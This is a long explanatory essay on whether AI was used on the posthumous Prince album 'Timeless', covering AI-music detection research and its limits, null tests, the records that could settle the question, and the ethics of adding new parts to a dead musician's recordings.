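The French streaming service Deezer scans new uploads for fully AI-generated music. In January 2025, it found about 10,000 such tracks a day, or a tenth of everything it received. A year later, it was finding about 60,000 a day, or 39%. In November 2025, Deezer estimated that these tracks made up only about 0.5% of streams.

The number of generated uploads explains why a listener who hears something odd would think of AI. But these figures provide almost no evidence about whether AI was used on *Timeless*, because most of the uploads come from unknown accounts that can produce songs in bulk, while *Timeless* is a Sony release with named musicians.

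Deezer also commissioned the best-known test of whether people can tell AI-generated music from music made by humans. In October 2025, the polling company Ipsos played three songs, two of them fully AI-generated, to 9,000 people in eight countries, and 97% failed to sort the three correctly.

The 97% seems to include people who got just one of the three songs wrong, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds. Someone guessing at random, with even odds on each song, would get all three right 12.5% of the time. Only 3% of participants did, which suggests that these particular songs were misleading. Three songs are also too few to show how well people do in general.

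A more careful experiment suggests that fans are somewhat better at recognizing AI music. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo and colleagues (2025) played people pairs of songs, one made by humans and one generated with Suno, and asked which was which. The generated songs came from ordinary users, so the researchers could not pick unusually good or bad ones. Listeners were more reliable when the two songs in a pair were similar, and said they relied mainly on the voice and on technical flaws in the sound.

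Prince fans were in an even better position because they could compare the leaked "Calabama" with the official version. Listeners can easily notice a new part this way, but they can't tell who or what played it. A few seconds of brass behind a real Prince vocal also offer far fewer clues than an entire generated song.

### Accusations against other artists

Listeners have sometimes been right to suspect AI. In late 2025, the dance song "I Run" by the duo Haven spread on TikTok, and many people thought they recognized the British singer Jorja Smith, who was not involved. Streaming services took the song down after complaints, and its makers admitted they had used Suno to transform a vocal sung by one of their own members. They then released a new version with a human singer.

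Viewers were at best half right when they accused the rapper and actor Will Smith of inventing fans. In August 2025, his YouTube channel posted clips of huge crowds chanting his name. Fortune (2025) reports that viewers pointed to visual glitches and to people in the background who all moved in the same way. The blogger Andy Baio traced the footage and found that the crowds came from Smith's real concerts. Someone had apparently used AI to animate still photographs of them, and YouTube had made things worse by running its own sharpening software on the clips.

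In another case, Apple Music advertised a Lady Gaga concert film with a picture of the singer's face as a burning candle, and people immediately asked whether AI had made it. Neither Apple nor Gaga confirmed or denied it, according to Creative Bloq's *Lady Gaga and Apple are facing a design controversy*. The article treats the "overly polished look" as a hallmark of AI but says the picture might be conventional computer graphics. People also infer AI from polish in music, which is just as unreliable because engineers have been making records sound too polished for decades.

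### How suspicion changes what people hear

People can like a piece of music less when they believe a machine made it. *AI composer bias* (Shank et al., 2023) reports three experiments on this. In the first, people listened to excerpts of electronic and classical music, rated how much they liked each one, and guessed whether a human or an AI had composed it. They gave lower ratings to the excerpts they attributed to AI.

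That could mean that suspecting AI makes people enjoy the music less, or that people suspect AI when the music already bores them. So in the other two experiments, the researchers told participants who had supposedly composed each excerpt. The label made no difference for electronic music. Classical music sounded more human to begin with, and participants liked those excerpts less when they believed an AI had written them.

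Both effects may have been at work with *Timeless*. The album disappointed many people before they knew about the horns, partly because of its sound. ArtistDirect quotes Michaelangelo Matos of Rolling Stone, who found it "flat, like a club soda left out in the sun," and Erlewine, who thought it was "scrubbed of the eccentricities" that enlivened even Prince's weaker late records. A fan who hears that kind of flatness in 2026 may well think of AI, and that thought could probably lower their opinion of a funk song with a live drummer as much as it lowered listeners' opinions of the classical excerpts. The comparison is loose, however, since Shank and colleagues asked about the composer, and nobody doubts that Prince wrote "Calabama."

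Most of what people noticed had simpler explanations. The April single may have sounded different from the leak because James had made a new mix, or because the leak was a poor copy. "Bestest Friend" has the late-career sound that Swensson noticed because Prince recorded it in 2012. She also guessed that Prince had added parts to "Calabama" later. She was right about the additions, but Boyer and two other horn players made them ten years after Prince died.

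## Can anyone check whether AI was used on the album?

Someone outside the estate can compare *Timeless* with leaked versions or run it through detection software. Either method might reveal something suspicious, but neither can show that AI wasn't used. The records that could show this belong to the estate and to Chris James, who mixed the album. No detection test of *Timeless* has turned up in the music press or in research papers, though a fan may have posted one on a forum.

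### Comparing the songs with bootlegs

Erlewine owns bootlegs of several of the songs, and in his September 1 review he compared three of them with the album versions. On "Tick Tick Bang" he heard a thudding metal guitar with "cartoonish distortion" that is missing from his copy of the 1981 recording. "Heaven" was three minutes shorter than his bootleg and had layers of guitar on what had been a synthesizer jam. "I Wonder" was slightly faster and longer than the bootleg and had bright synthesizers that the bootleg lacked.

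Erlewine wrote that these could be different versions, particularly "I Wonder." He was probably right about that song, because it later emerged that the album contains Prince's 1991 reworking. If the bootleg is the 1989 recording, Prince could have added the synthesizers himself. The timing also fits, because speeding up a tape makes it shorter, so a version that is both faster and longer is probably a different performance or a longer edit.

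"Tick Tick Bang" is harder to explain. Erlewine thought Prince was unlikely to have added the guitar later, because he remade the whole song for *Graffiti Bridge*. But since Prince went back to the song, he could have tried a guitar on the old tape before deciding to start again. Or the guitar may have been on the 1981 multitrack all along, and whoever made the bootlegged mix left it out. James could also have added the distortion while mixing, as engineers sometimes do with a clean guitar. In each case, the estate's later claim that only "Calabama" had posthumous overdubs would still be true.

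The missing three minutes of "Heaven" don't contradict that claim either, because removing part of a recording isn't overdubbing. They would contradict Spicer's statement that "nothing was edited," unless Prince made the cut himself or recorded a shorter version.

Erlewine's other suspicions are weaker. He counted at least two songs with overdubs, but Boyer had confirmed only the horns on "Calabama." Erlewine inferred the second case from the guitar on "Tick Tick Bang." The heavy gloss he heard on "With This Tear" could come from the new mix.

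### Subtracting one recording from another

Fans could try a null test, which subtracts one recording from another to show how they differ. A CD stores sound as 44,100 numbers per second for each of its two channels. Subtracting a recording from an identical copy leaves only zeros, which play back as silence. If the copy has an added horn part and everything else is the same, only the horns remain.

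Subtracting one recording from the other works only if the two line up almost perfectly. If one is late by a single digital sample, or about 23 millionths of a second, a 100 Hz bass note still cancels to about 1% of its strength, but a 10,000 Hz sound, in the range of a cymbal, comes out about 30% stronger than before. A bootleg copied from a cassette also drifts in speed, so it would not stay aligned for long.

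A new mix defeats the test even with perfect alignment. Suppose an old mix contains a voice V, a guitar G and drums D. The engineer raises the voice by one decibel, which few listeners would notice, lowers the guitar by two, and adds horns H. The subtraction gives:

(1.12V + 0.79G + D + H) − (V + G + D) = 0.12V − 0.21G + H

The horns are still there, but so are a faint voice and guitar, and new echo and filtering leave more behind. The result is a faint copy of the whole band, in which loud horns would stand out but a quiet added part could easily be missed. Since James remixed the whole album, subtracting an old leak from any of its songs would give a similar result.

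The test could still help show whether the raw "Calabama" on the October EP was mixed in 2003 or recently. If an engineer made it by muting the horns in James's session, it and the *Timeless* version should nearly cancel out everywhere except the bridge. If they don't, the raw version is probably an older mix, though different mastering could also keep them from cancelling. Anyone with lossless copies of both could try this.

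### How software finds a generator's traces

Subtraction can isolate a new part but can't identify what made it. Detection software looks for marks that generators leave in the sound.

A music generator usually produces a compact code, which a decoder expands into audio. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why this expansion leaves artifacts in the audio. The researchers work at Deezer, which has a commercial interest in detecting AI music.

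The decoder expands the code in several layers called deconvolutions. A layer that makes its input eight times longer inserts seven zeros between each number and the next, then smooths the result with a short filter learned in training.

A signal's spectrum is the amount of energy it has at each frequency. Inserting the zeros adds copies of the original spectrum at higher frequencies. The signals inside a decoder usually have a constant offset, which appears in the spectrum as a spike at 0 Hz, so each copy contains that spike too. The filter is often only three to seven numbers long, which is too short to remove all of these spikes.

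The next layer copies the spikes again. Encodec, a widely used decoder, has four layers that lengthen the signal by factors of 8, 5, 4 and 2, or 320 times in total. The theory predicts 161 spikes, one every 150 Hz up to the top of Encodec's range at 24,000 Hz.

The positions of the spikes depend on how the decoder is built. The researchers trained another decoder, DAC, four times, varying the music or the random starting values, and the spikes appeared in the same places each time. So a generator trained entirely on Prince's records would still produce its usual spikes.

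The software finds these spikes by averaging the spectrum over a whole track. The notes change constantly, so they blur into a smooth slope, while the spikes stay at the same frequencies. The software then subtracts the slope, keeps the range from about 5,000 to 16,000 Hz, and uses a simple statistical formula to test whether the remaining spikes match those of a known generator.

In tests on commercial generators, this method correctly identified 99.97% of human recordings and detected every track from Suno v3.5 and from one version of Udio, a rival service. But it detected only 40% of tracks from another Udio version that was not in its training data.

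### What breaks the detectors

Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, had already shown that a detector's high accuracy can be fragile. They ran 25,000 real tracks through several decoders to make copies with the same music plus the decoders' marks. A neural network learned to tell the copies from the originals with 99.8% accuracy.

The researchers then altered the copies in ways that anyone can with free software. After they shifted the pitch by up to two semitones, the network detected about 1% of the Encodec copies. Saving the highest-quality Encodec copies as small AAC files, a common format for online audio, cut detection to 0.8%. Detection mostly stayed above 90% when they applied equalization or echo, both common in mixing. When they trained the network on one family of decoders and tested it on another, it usually detected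 almost nothing.

Scores near zero mean that the network labeled almost everything real, since guessing at random would get about half of the answers right. Afchar and colleagues conclude that "real" seems to be its default answer when it detects no familiar marks. A clean result for *Timeless* would therefore not rule out that a producer had used a generator unfamiliar to the network, or that later processing had hidden the generator's traces.

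Newer detectors do better on some of these tests. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 of them on a collection of about 361,000 tracks. The best had 99.5% to 99.8% accuracy on unaltered music from familiar generators. The table shows how five of them did under harder conditions. The first three columns of figures give the share of AI tracks each detector missed, and the last gives the share of human recordings it wrongly flagged.

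| Detector | Human music remixed by AI | AI music saved as MP3 | AI music with pitch or tempo changed | False alarms on music uploaded before 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's spike method | 36.8% | 12.3% | 93.6% | 5.6% |
| AST, a neural network | 4.8% | 24.9% | 4.2% | 20.2% |
| M5, a neural network | 20.1% | 15.2% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| ResNet18+Spec, a neural network | 0.0% | 0.9% | 11.3% | Over 40% |
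| Ircam Amplify, a commercial service | 39.6% | 63.6% | 42.1% | Not tested |

The false alarms matter most for *Timeless* because Prince recorded eight of its ten songs before 2010. The network that caught every AI remix also flagged over 40% of the older human recordings, so its result for a Prince outtake would be very weak evidence. Deezer's method raised far fewer false alarms, but Liu and colleagues point out that it may be biased toward labeling music as human.

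A fan would probably use a commercial detection service, but the two in the study did badly even on unaltered tracks. Ircam Amplify missed 29% of the AI music. Resemble AI, a company known mainly for detecting fake speech, flagged 71% of the human music as AI.

Percentages from different papers are hard to compare. *ArtifactBench* (2026) points out that researchers use different excerpt lengths and training music, and combine and calibrate their scores differently, so a detector with a higher published figure isn't necessarily better.

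Researchers can fix some of these weaknesses. Playing a track 10% faster multiplies every frequency by 1.1, which moves the spikes away from where a detector expects them. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) puts the spectrum on a logarithmic scale, where a change of speed moves all the spikes by the same distance. The software slides the known pattern along this scale until it fits, which also gives the size of the speed change. On sped-up and slowed-down tracks from Suno v5, it scored 0.986 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.675 for the older Deezer method.

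This would help if James had corrected the speed of an old tape after adding a generated part. But the detector has to be trained on each generator separately, and Dugelay and colleagues did not test it on equalization or compression. They also warn that a false alarm can irreparably harm a musician, so they want a person to review the result before anyone acts on it.

### When only one part is generated

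Most of these tests check whether a machine generated a whole track, which nobody suspects of *Timeless*. Fans worried that a generated part had been added to a song Prince recorded, and until 2026 there was almost no research on detecting that.

In *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026), Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues took 150 songs with separate vocal and backing tracks. To imitate AI generation, they passed the vocals, the backing, both or neither through Encodec, then mixed the two back together. Their detector was right every time when both parts were real or both had gone through Encodec.

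The software flagged at least 97% of the songs with altered backing behind a real voice. When the voice was altered and the backing was real, it flagged 55% at the normal balance and 12% when the researchers turned the voice down by 12 decibels, to less than half its normal loudness. They suggest that the backing is easier to detect because drums and cymbals fill the high frequencies where the software looks for spikes. Singers also pause, so the voice contributes less to an average over the whole song.

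In *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026) tried more combinations of instruments, making over 21,000 mixes from 240 songs. They measured how much of each mix's sound energy came from parts that had gone through Encodec. A standard detector was over 99% accurate on fully real or fully altered music, but it typically gave a score of about 0.05 out of 1 when less than half of the energy came from altered parts. Someone reading that score as a probability would think the song was almost certainly human. The detector reacted strongly to drums and guitar, weakly to vocals, and hardly at all to bass.

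If a machine had generated the horns on "Calabama", they would have been hard to detect in a test of the whole song. If they carried a fifth of the energy during a 20-second bridge and were silent otherwise, they would account for about 2% of the song's energy. Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues also trained a model to estimate the AI share directly, with an average error of about 8 percentage points. It gave fully human mixes an AI share of 5% to 10%, so it could not have distinguished a true share of 2% from none. Testing the bridge on its own would give a much better chance of detecting AI-generated horns.

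Using source separation to split a song into parts and check each one can falsely flag a real voice as AI. When Rigaud and colleagues tested this with a real singer over altered backing, the detector flagged the separated voice as AI 95% of the time. The separation software had apparently spread the marks from the backing into the voice. A fan who tried this on a Prince song with one generated guitar part could easily conclude that his singing was fake.

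Separation software often uses the same kind of layers as a music generator, so it might leave similar marks. Rigaud and colleagues raise this possibility, though the example they examined closely showed no sign of it. If James did use such software to rescue an old stereo tape, a detector might flag a song as AI-generated even though Prince played every note.

*A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection* (Namballa, Rigaud and Hennequin, 2026) describes a better way to use separation. The method divides the song into patches, each covering a narrow band of frequency and a short stretch of time, and estimates how likely each patch is to contain AI sound. It uses the separated parts only to map where each instrument is loudest. If the patches likely to contain AI sound keep coinciding with those where the guitar is loudest, the guitar is probably AI-generated.

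The method worked well for vocals, drums and guitar but raised more false alarms on piano. It did no better than chance on bass, so the final version leaves bass out. Horns were not tested as a separate category. The method assumes that each part is entirely real or entirely generated, so it is not designed to find one repaired word in a real vocal.

All three studies used Encodec copies instead of music from Suno or Udio, and none put the mixes through normal studio processing, so their exact percentages may not apply to a commercial album. But the other instruments on such an album would surely still cover up part of whatever marks a generator leaves, making AI use harder to detect.

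### Detecting an imitated voice

Developers of fake-singing detectors use methods from systems built to recognize fake speech. They train the detectors on real and synthetic voices to pick up small differences in the sound. Sounding like Prince would not show that a voice is real, because an imitation is meant to sound like him.

Backing music makes these differences harder to find. Rigaud and colleagues describe SingFake, a 2024 study in which training on separated vocals instead of full songs helped some systems but not others. They also mention research on recognizing which singer a cloned voice imitates. In that research, software using the full mix lost much more accuracy on clones than software using only the vocals.

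Prince's vocals would be hard for any of these tools to assess because he layered his own voice heavily and, in the 1980s, sometimes altered the tape speed to make it higher. Software trained on ordinary singing might misclassify the result as AI-generated. Testers could get some idea of the risk by running the same detector on albums he released before AI voice imitation existed. If it flags those too, flagging *Timeless* would be only weak evidence that AI was used.

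### What a result would be worth

As an illustration, if a detector wrongly flags 1% of human recordings, testing ten of them gives about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Cutting each recording into six excerpts and treating all sixty as independent tests raises that chance to about 45% (1 − 0.99⁶⁰), though the real figure would be somewhat lower because excerpts from the same song sound alike. A fan who tests the whole album in pieces and posts the worst result could therefore start a scandal about an album made without AI.

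A clean result is also weak evidence that AI wasn't used. Suppose 5% of songs like these contain a generated part, and the detector catches 60% of those. Out of 1,000 songs, 50 have a generated part, and the detector catches 30 and misses 20. It also passes about 940 of the 950 human songs. So about 960 songs pass, and 20 of them, or about 2%, contain a generated part, compared with 5% of all the songs.

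The 12% detection rate that Rigaud and colleagues measured would be more realistic for a quiet imitated voice. At that rate, a test that found no AI would lower the estimated probability that AI was used only from 5% to about 4.5%.

If a detector had a 1% false alarm rate, a flag would raise a 5% suspicion of AI use to about 76%. With a 5.6% false alarm rate, which Deezer's method had on older music, a flag would raise it only to about 36%. A flag would justify asking James what is on the track, but it would not prove that he used AI.

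### Records that could settle it

James worked from archived recordings, and his recording software would normally have saved a session file for each song, listing every part, the audio file it comes from, and its effects and their settings. A real horn player also tends to leave behind false starts and several takes, while a generated part is finished from the start. The file dates help too, although copying a file can change them and a determined person can fake them.

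The table sets out what the main records could show for each of the five things people can mean by AI.

| Use of AI | Session files | Original recordings | Invoices | Sworn statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated instruments | A part that arrived as one finished file | Which parts are new | Payments to real players | Players on their own parts, James on the rest |
| Imitated voice | An imported vocal or voice software | Whether Prince sang those words | Payment to a substitute singer | James and any such singer |
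| Source separation | Separated parts in place of original tracks | Whether a multitrack survives, making separation unnecessary | Very little | James |
| Noise removal and restoration | The software, unless someone cleaned the sound beforehand | What the cleaning changed | Perhaps a restoration studio's bill | James and whoever digitized the tapes |
| Automatic mixing or mastering | The software and its settings | Nothing | Perhaps an online service's fee | James |

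Invoices are the weakest evidence of whether AI was used. A payment to Boyer supports his account of playing on "Calabama," but the lack of a bill for AI software doesn't show that AI wasn't used, because many tools cost little or come free with other programs.

The original recordings are much stronger evidence, and they make subtraction useful. An auditor could subtract the archive's digital copy of Prince's vocal track from the unmixed vocal track in James's session. If nothing remains, the vocal is untouched. The auditor would need a digital copy made before work on the album began, because playing an old tape again introduces small changes in speed.

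The estate could hand over a cleaned-up session, but the auditor could check for this by exporting the mix from the session and subtracting James's final mix, which should also leave almost nothing. Some effects vary slightly each time they run, so the match might not be perfect, but a hidden guitar or a replaced line of singing would be obvious. The auditor could then compare the final mix with the album, allowing for the mastering. WDLT-FM's *Prince Opens His Vault With Career-Spanning New Album Timeless* (2026) reports that the estate released the album with Legacy Recordings, Sony's reissue label, which may have its own copies of the masters.

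ArtistDirect's report suggests that James asked for new parts on several songs. If he did, his messages would show which songs, and the session files would show whether he used anything he received.

A sworn statement from James would be the easiest check. It would be stronger evidence than an Instagram post, since lying under oath can be a crime, at least in a court case. It would have to address each of the five uses of AI separately for every song on the album.

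The estate does not appear to have published any session files, invoices or sworn statements about *Timeless*, or to have announced an outside audit.

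## Should a dead musician's unfinished recording be completed?

The estate defends the new horns on "Calabama" on the grounds that Prince calls for them on the tape, the players had worked with him, his own parts remain, and he often had other musicians add horns to his songs. Cashmere describes this position as one of completion rather than reconstruction, since the estate believes it carried out a wish Prince expressed on the tape.

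That is a reasonable reading of the 2003 session. The only credited performers are Prince and the drummer John Blackwell, so probably nobody at Paisley Park that day could have played a brass part. Musicians who want horns but have no horn players often play the line on a keyboard and hire players later. But funk singers have been shouting to their bands on record since James Brown, and Prince may simply have liked calling for horns and getting a synthesizer, which would sound the same on tape.

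### How Prince used horn players

In a statement quoted by MusicRadar, the estate called the overdub "consistent with Prince's songwriting and production approach on numerous previous recordings." Documented sessions support a good part of this broad claim.

On October 6, 1986, Prince re-recorded "Witness 4 the Prosecution" at Sunset Sound studio after the country singer Deborah Allen asked him for a song. His band, the Revolution, had played on the original. According to That Eric Alper's *The Prince Estate Releases Previously Unheard Track “Witness 4 The Prosecution”*, Prince performed almost all of the new version himself, with Eric Leeds on saxophone and Atlanta Bliss on trumpet.

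Prince also left his collaborators some freedom. In The Current's *Prince* (2020), a radio series about the album *Sign o' the Times*, his former keyboardist Lisa Coleman says Leeds brought a lot to the band through his horn arrangements. Fellow keyboardist Matt Fink says horns gave Prince a new "musical toy". There are also examples on *Timeless*. Michael B. Nelson played trombone on "Bestest Friend" in 2012 and, if Goldies Parade is right, Prince left the orchestral part of "With This Tear" to Clare Fischer.

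But none of these sessions shows Prince using synthesizers as placeholders and then having brass players record over them, which is what the estate needs to show. He may well have done so at some point in his long career, but the estate did not name a song where he did.

Prince was also alive for all of those sessions, so he could change what the players gave him. He told Guitar Player in an interview published in January 2000 that he used "punch-ins and spot-erasing as a compositional style." Punching in means re-recording a short passage over an existing take, and spot-erasing means deleting one. Working this way, he might have kept all of Boyer's horn line, kept two notes of it, or gone back to the synthesizer. In a July 2004 interview with the magazine, which survives in *A Lot of Cats Don't Work on Their Rhythm Enough*, he said he sometimes preferred his own drums and keyboards to anyone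 else's. He had recorded "Calabama" only a year and a half earlier, so it is harder to assume that he meant its keyboard part to be temporary.

### Thirteen years without horns

Opponents of the overdub regard the synthesizer as part of a historical document because it is what Prince put in that gap in January 2003. He never replaced it in the remaining thirteen years of his life.

Prince had access to horn players. Boyer was in his band around 2003 and played on the 2006 remake, "Prince and the Band." Aagaard's *Prince* (2026), a review in the Norwegian music magazine Puls, covers a newly released Las Vegas concert from January 20, 2007. The band that night had Boyer on trombone, Mike Phillips on saxophone and Lee Hogans on trumpet, and it played "Prince and the Band" in the middle of a long "Musicology." So for part of this song, Prince had on stage the same three instruments that the estate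 added in 2026. In January 2013 he played a Minneapolis club with six horns, according to MPR News' *Prince jams with his hometown fans* (2013).

Cashmere, setting out the opposing view, writes that Prince "made the decision not to replace" the synthesizer, but this is doubtful. Prince seems to have set the whole song aside, so we can infer little about what he thought of its bridge. He was also willing to work on old tapes, and went back to a 1988 recording for his 1999 album *Rave Un2 the Joy Fantastic*, so a long gap did not mean that he considered a recording finished.

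That is the best reply to the thirteen years, but it helps the estate less than it might seem to, because Prince did go back to "Calabama." When he wanted a full band on that material in 2006, he recorded it again and left the 2003 version alone. The estate can answer that the remake has a trombonist on it, which shows he heard horns in the music. Both inferences are fair, but neither shows what he wanted in those few seconds of the 2003 recording.

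Nobody can confirm that Prince would have approved Boyer's part, but the estate's best answer is that the same is true of everything it does. Prince did not approve the running order of *Timeless*, Chris James's mixes, or the release of most Vault songs, and few of the people angry about the horns want the Vault closed. If a release could be justified only by his approval, fans would also have to give up the box sets they liked.

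But remixing Prince's recordings is different from adding new parts to them, just as choosing which of a dead writer's letters to print is different from adding a paragraph to one. Everything in a new mix is something Prince recorded or had the chance to reject, but he never heard the horns added in 2026. An engineer's heavy effects can blur this distinction, but "Calabama" clearly has new parts.

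### What Prince said about completing dead musicians' work

In a 1998 interview with Guitar World, Prince gave his opinion of "Free as a Bird," a song that the three surviving Beatles built in the 1990s from a recording by John Lennon, who had died in 1980.

American Songwriter's *The Beatles Song Prince Considered "Demonic"* describes how the surviving Beatles completed an unfinished song that Lennon had recorded at home in 1977, singing at the piano into a cassette recorder. They added instruments and sang more verses. The producer Jeff Lynne and the engineer Geoff Emerick tried to make Lennon's voice stand out from the piano, which was on the same tape, and added an effect to his voice to recall "Strawberry Fields Forever." The single reached number two in Britain and won a Grammy.

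Prince objected to "manipulating John Lennon's voice to have him singing from across the grave." He said this would never happen to him, and that preventing it was another reason he wanted artistic control.

These words usually circulate secondhand, and the articles that repeat them differ on the details. The Fader's *Prince hated holograms before they were even invented* (2018) dates the interview to ten years earlier, or 2008, but the correct year is 1998. Prince's official online discography quotes other parts of a Guitar World interview from that year in its entries for *Crystal Ball* and *Newpower Soul*. The Fader also presents his answer as a comment on holograms, while American Songwriter presents it as a comment on manipulating songs. According to VRROOM's *Prince In 1998*, the question began with what digital editing had made possible. Prince was evidently asked about playing with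 the dead, since he replied that if he had been meant to jam with Duke Ellington, they would have lived in the same age, and he called the idea "the most demonic thing imaginable."

Read narrowly, none of this covers "Calabama." The estate did not make Prince sing anything new, and he and Boyer did live in the same age and play together for years. But he also said that "everything is as it is, and it should be," which is hard to reconcile with adding a horn section to his tape ten years after his death. Prince objected to the Beatles project even though it had protections that "Calabama" lacked. Lennon's widow, Yoko Ono, supplied the tapes, and Paul McCartney told her that she could veto the result. Lennon's former bandmates finished the song, and everyone knew what they had done.

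The Beatles' former producer, George Martin, made a similar distinction more gently. He didn't object to reviving an old Nat King Cole record, but having Cole sing with his daughter was "another thing." He disliked the idea of putting the dead Lennon in a group with the living, though he thought Lynne had done a terrific job of it.

Prince was willing to release old music. In 1998 he put out *Crystal Ball*, a collection of his own outtakes. His notes for it say he never meant one song, "PoomPoom," for any album and only wanted to make a woman laugh. He had also recorded with Miles Davis, who died in 1991. In Far Out's *The artist Prince called “indescribable” to work with*, he says he would wait to release those recordings "until the spirit moves me," perhaps on Davis's birthday or the anniversary of his death. So the common argument that he would have wanted everything in the Vault to stay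 there is weak. In both cases, though, he expected to choose what to release and when himself.

He also told Guitar World that he wanted his records to work as a whole and not as "a collection of unconnected little bits." An album with one or two songs from each period of his career is fairly close to such a collection. If the estate must follow his 1998 opinions, they count against *Timeless* with or without horns. But he changed his mind often, and he lived another eighteen years after giving them.

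### The projection at the Super Bowl

Prince's managers had faced this problem before, in February 2018, when reports spread that Justin Timberlake would perform with a hologram of Prince at the Super Bowl halftime show in Minneapolis. Sheila E., a percussionist and singer once engaged to Prince, objected publicly. According to Complex (2018), she said Prince had asked her to make sure nobody ever made a hologram of him because he found the idea demonic. She then spoke to Timberlake and announced there would be no hologram.

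Timberlake sang "I Would Die 4 U" at a piano while film of Prince from *Purple Rain* played on a huge sheet. Gabler (2018) reports in *At Super Bowl LII halftime, Justin Timberlake turns Minneapolis purple* that Prince's voice came from the original *Purple Rain* stems, the separate tracks behind the finished recording. Live Design's *Prince Projection At The Super Bowl LII Halftime Show* reports that the producers had worked with the estate, which the bank Comerica then ran.

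Prince's family was divided over holograms. The Fader reports that his sister Tyka Nelson had been considering one for a series of shows only months earlier. His half-brother Omarr Baker had said that the family refused to approve one. The Daily Beast's *Prince’s Family Approves of Justin Timberlake Super Bowl Half-Time Tribute* reports that after the game, Baker posted the dictionary definition of "hologram" with a thumbs-up for Timberlake. Vice reports that Sheila E. was also content with the projection.

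Yamat writes in *Intellectual Property Challenges of Celebrity Holograms* that Timberlake's tribute drew heavy criticism because of what Prince had said about singing from the grave. The critics had a point, because although projecting film on a sheet avoided the word "hologram," Timberlake was still singing a duet with a dead man who had called that sort of thing demonic. This seems to go against Prince's stated wishes more directly than the "Calabama" horns do. But millions of people could see what was happening, and nobody left thinking that Prince had recorded a duet with Timberlake.

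Prince's collaborators have never agreed about the Vault either. Cashmere writes that some of them think the unreleased music should stay untouched because Prince did not release it, while others see it as an archive that people should be able to hear. Cashmere does not say who holds which view. In the *Timeless* dispute, Boyer recorded a new part, while ArtistDirect reports that Nelson declined to, apparently without giving a public reason.

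### Jimi Hendrix's replaced bands

Producer Alan Douglas's work on Jimi Hendrix's tapes is the usual warning against completing a dead musician's recordings. Hendrix died in 1970 and left many hours of unfinished tape. Douglas used some of it for two albums in 1975, *Crash Landing* and *Midnight Lightning*. He kept Hendrix's voice and guitar but replaced much of the original bass and drums with new parts by session musicians who had not been Hendrix's bandmates. He also added other guitars, put female backing singers on the song "Crash Landing," and gave himself a co-writing credit on several songs.

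Douglas credited the new players on the sleeves. *Crash Landing* reached the American top five. The albums still became notorious, and Hendrix's family let them go out of print after winning control of the recordings in the 1990s. Cashmere writes that the Hendrix archive has since moved toward restoring and presenting original recordings instead of adding performances to them. In 2013, 38 years after Douglas's version, it released the song "Crash Landing" with musicians from Hendrix's own session.

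Douglas changed far more than the makers of *Timeless* did, as Cashmere points out. He also removed the parts of a bassist and a drummer who had reacted to Hendrix in the room, and replaced them with musicians reacting to a tape. Nobody has suggested that the estate changed Blackwell's drumming on "Calabama," and the only part the new horns may have replaced was Prince's own.

The Hendrix albums matter to the present dispute because they had printed credits, and people who knew exactly what Douglas had done still thought he should not have done it.

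### The Beatles' "Now and Then"

"Now and Then" was on the tapes that Ono gave McCartney in 1994, along with "Free as a Bird." The three surviving Beatles tried to finish it in 1995 and gave up, partly because they could not separate Lennon's voice from the piano and a loud hum. By 2022, source separation had improved enough for software developed by the film director Peter Jackson's team to isolate the voice, and McCartney and Ringo Starr recorded new parts around it. They used guitar that George Harrison, who died in 2001, had played at the 1995 sessions. They also added strings, and took backing vocals from old Beatles records.

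They also cut a section that comes before the chorus in Lennon's home recording, and some fans who knew the bootleg missed it. That was arguably a bigger change to the composition than a few bars of brass in "Calabama," because Lennon had written and sung those lines.

The disclosure was thorough, but it confused people at first. When McCartney said in June 2023 that AI had helped with a last Beatles record, many assumed that software was imitating Lennon. He then explained that nobody had created anything synthetically. That November, a short documentary showing the process came out the day before the song, which went to number one in Britain and later won a Grammy.

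Cashmere fairly cites the song as an example of openness, but it is an odd model of what Prince would have accepted, because it is the same kind of project as "Free as a Bird," with the same dead singer and better software. The Beatles' openness would address the complaint Prince's fans made in 2026, that nobody had told them, but not the one Prince made in 1998.

### Does it matter whether a person plays the new part?

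AI was used on "Now and Then", but living musicians added the new notes. People also played all the new notes on "Calabama", and the estate says nobody used AI. Whether a record involved AI is therefore a separate question from whether someone changed the music. Only the second matters to a listener who wants to hear the recording as Prince left it, because Lynn Grissett's trumpet is as much an addition to the 2003 tape as a generated one would be.

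There is still a reason to prefer Grissett to a generator. A player who worked with Prince remembers what he liked and what he stopped in rehearsal, and much of that was never recorded for software to learn from. This reason is strongest for Boyer, who knew Prince in the right period and had played a version of the song with him, and weaker for Crutchfield and Grissett, who knew him in 2012. Such memories only make a better guess more likely, and a generator that happened to make a more convincing one would have the advantage.

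Prince's own taste is a stronger reason. He often told audiences they were hearing "real music by real musicians," according to a MusicRadar article about a 1999 interview with the Belgian duo Soulwax. In that interview he complained that the kid making music on a bedroom computer could not play an instrument. Anyone who says they are completing his work as he would have wanted should take that seriously. But he was not consistent about machines. He used drum machines and synthesizers throughout his career, and he had played the electronic part that the estate covered with real brass.

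Imitating Prince's voice would be much worse than adding a trumpet because it would mislead listeners. A skilled human impersonator, like the one skeptics suspected on Michael Jackson's 2010 album, would mislead them just as badly. AI deserves more suspicion in practice because it makes imitations easy to make and hard to catch.

### Objecting to the change and objecting to the silence

Fans made two easily confused complaints about "Calabama." They said the estate should not have added horns and that it should have disclosed adding them.

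The petitioner who compared the overdub to "painting over the Mona Lisa" was making the first complaint. Because the multitrack survives, releasing the overdub is more like selling a retouched print as a photograph of the painting, and the problem is then partly how it is described. The Second Disc objected mainly to the lack of disclosure.

Swensson's case shows the harm the silence did. She knows Prince's music very well, but she couldn't tell from the sleeve whether he had added the parts himself, and she might have credited him with a choice his estate had made.

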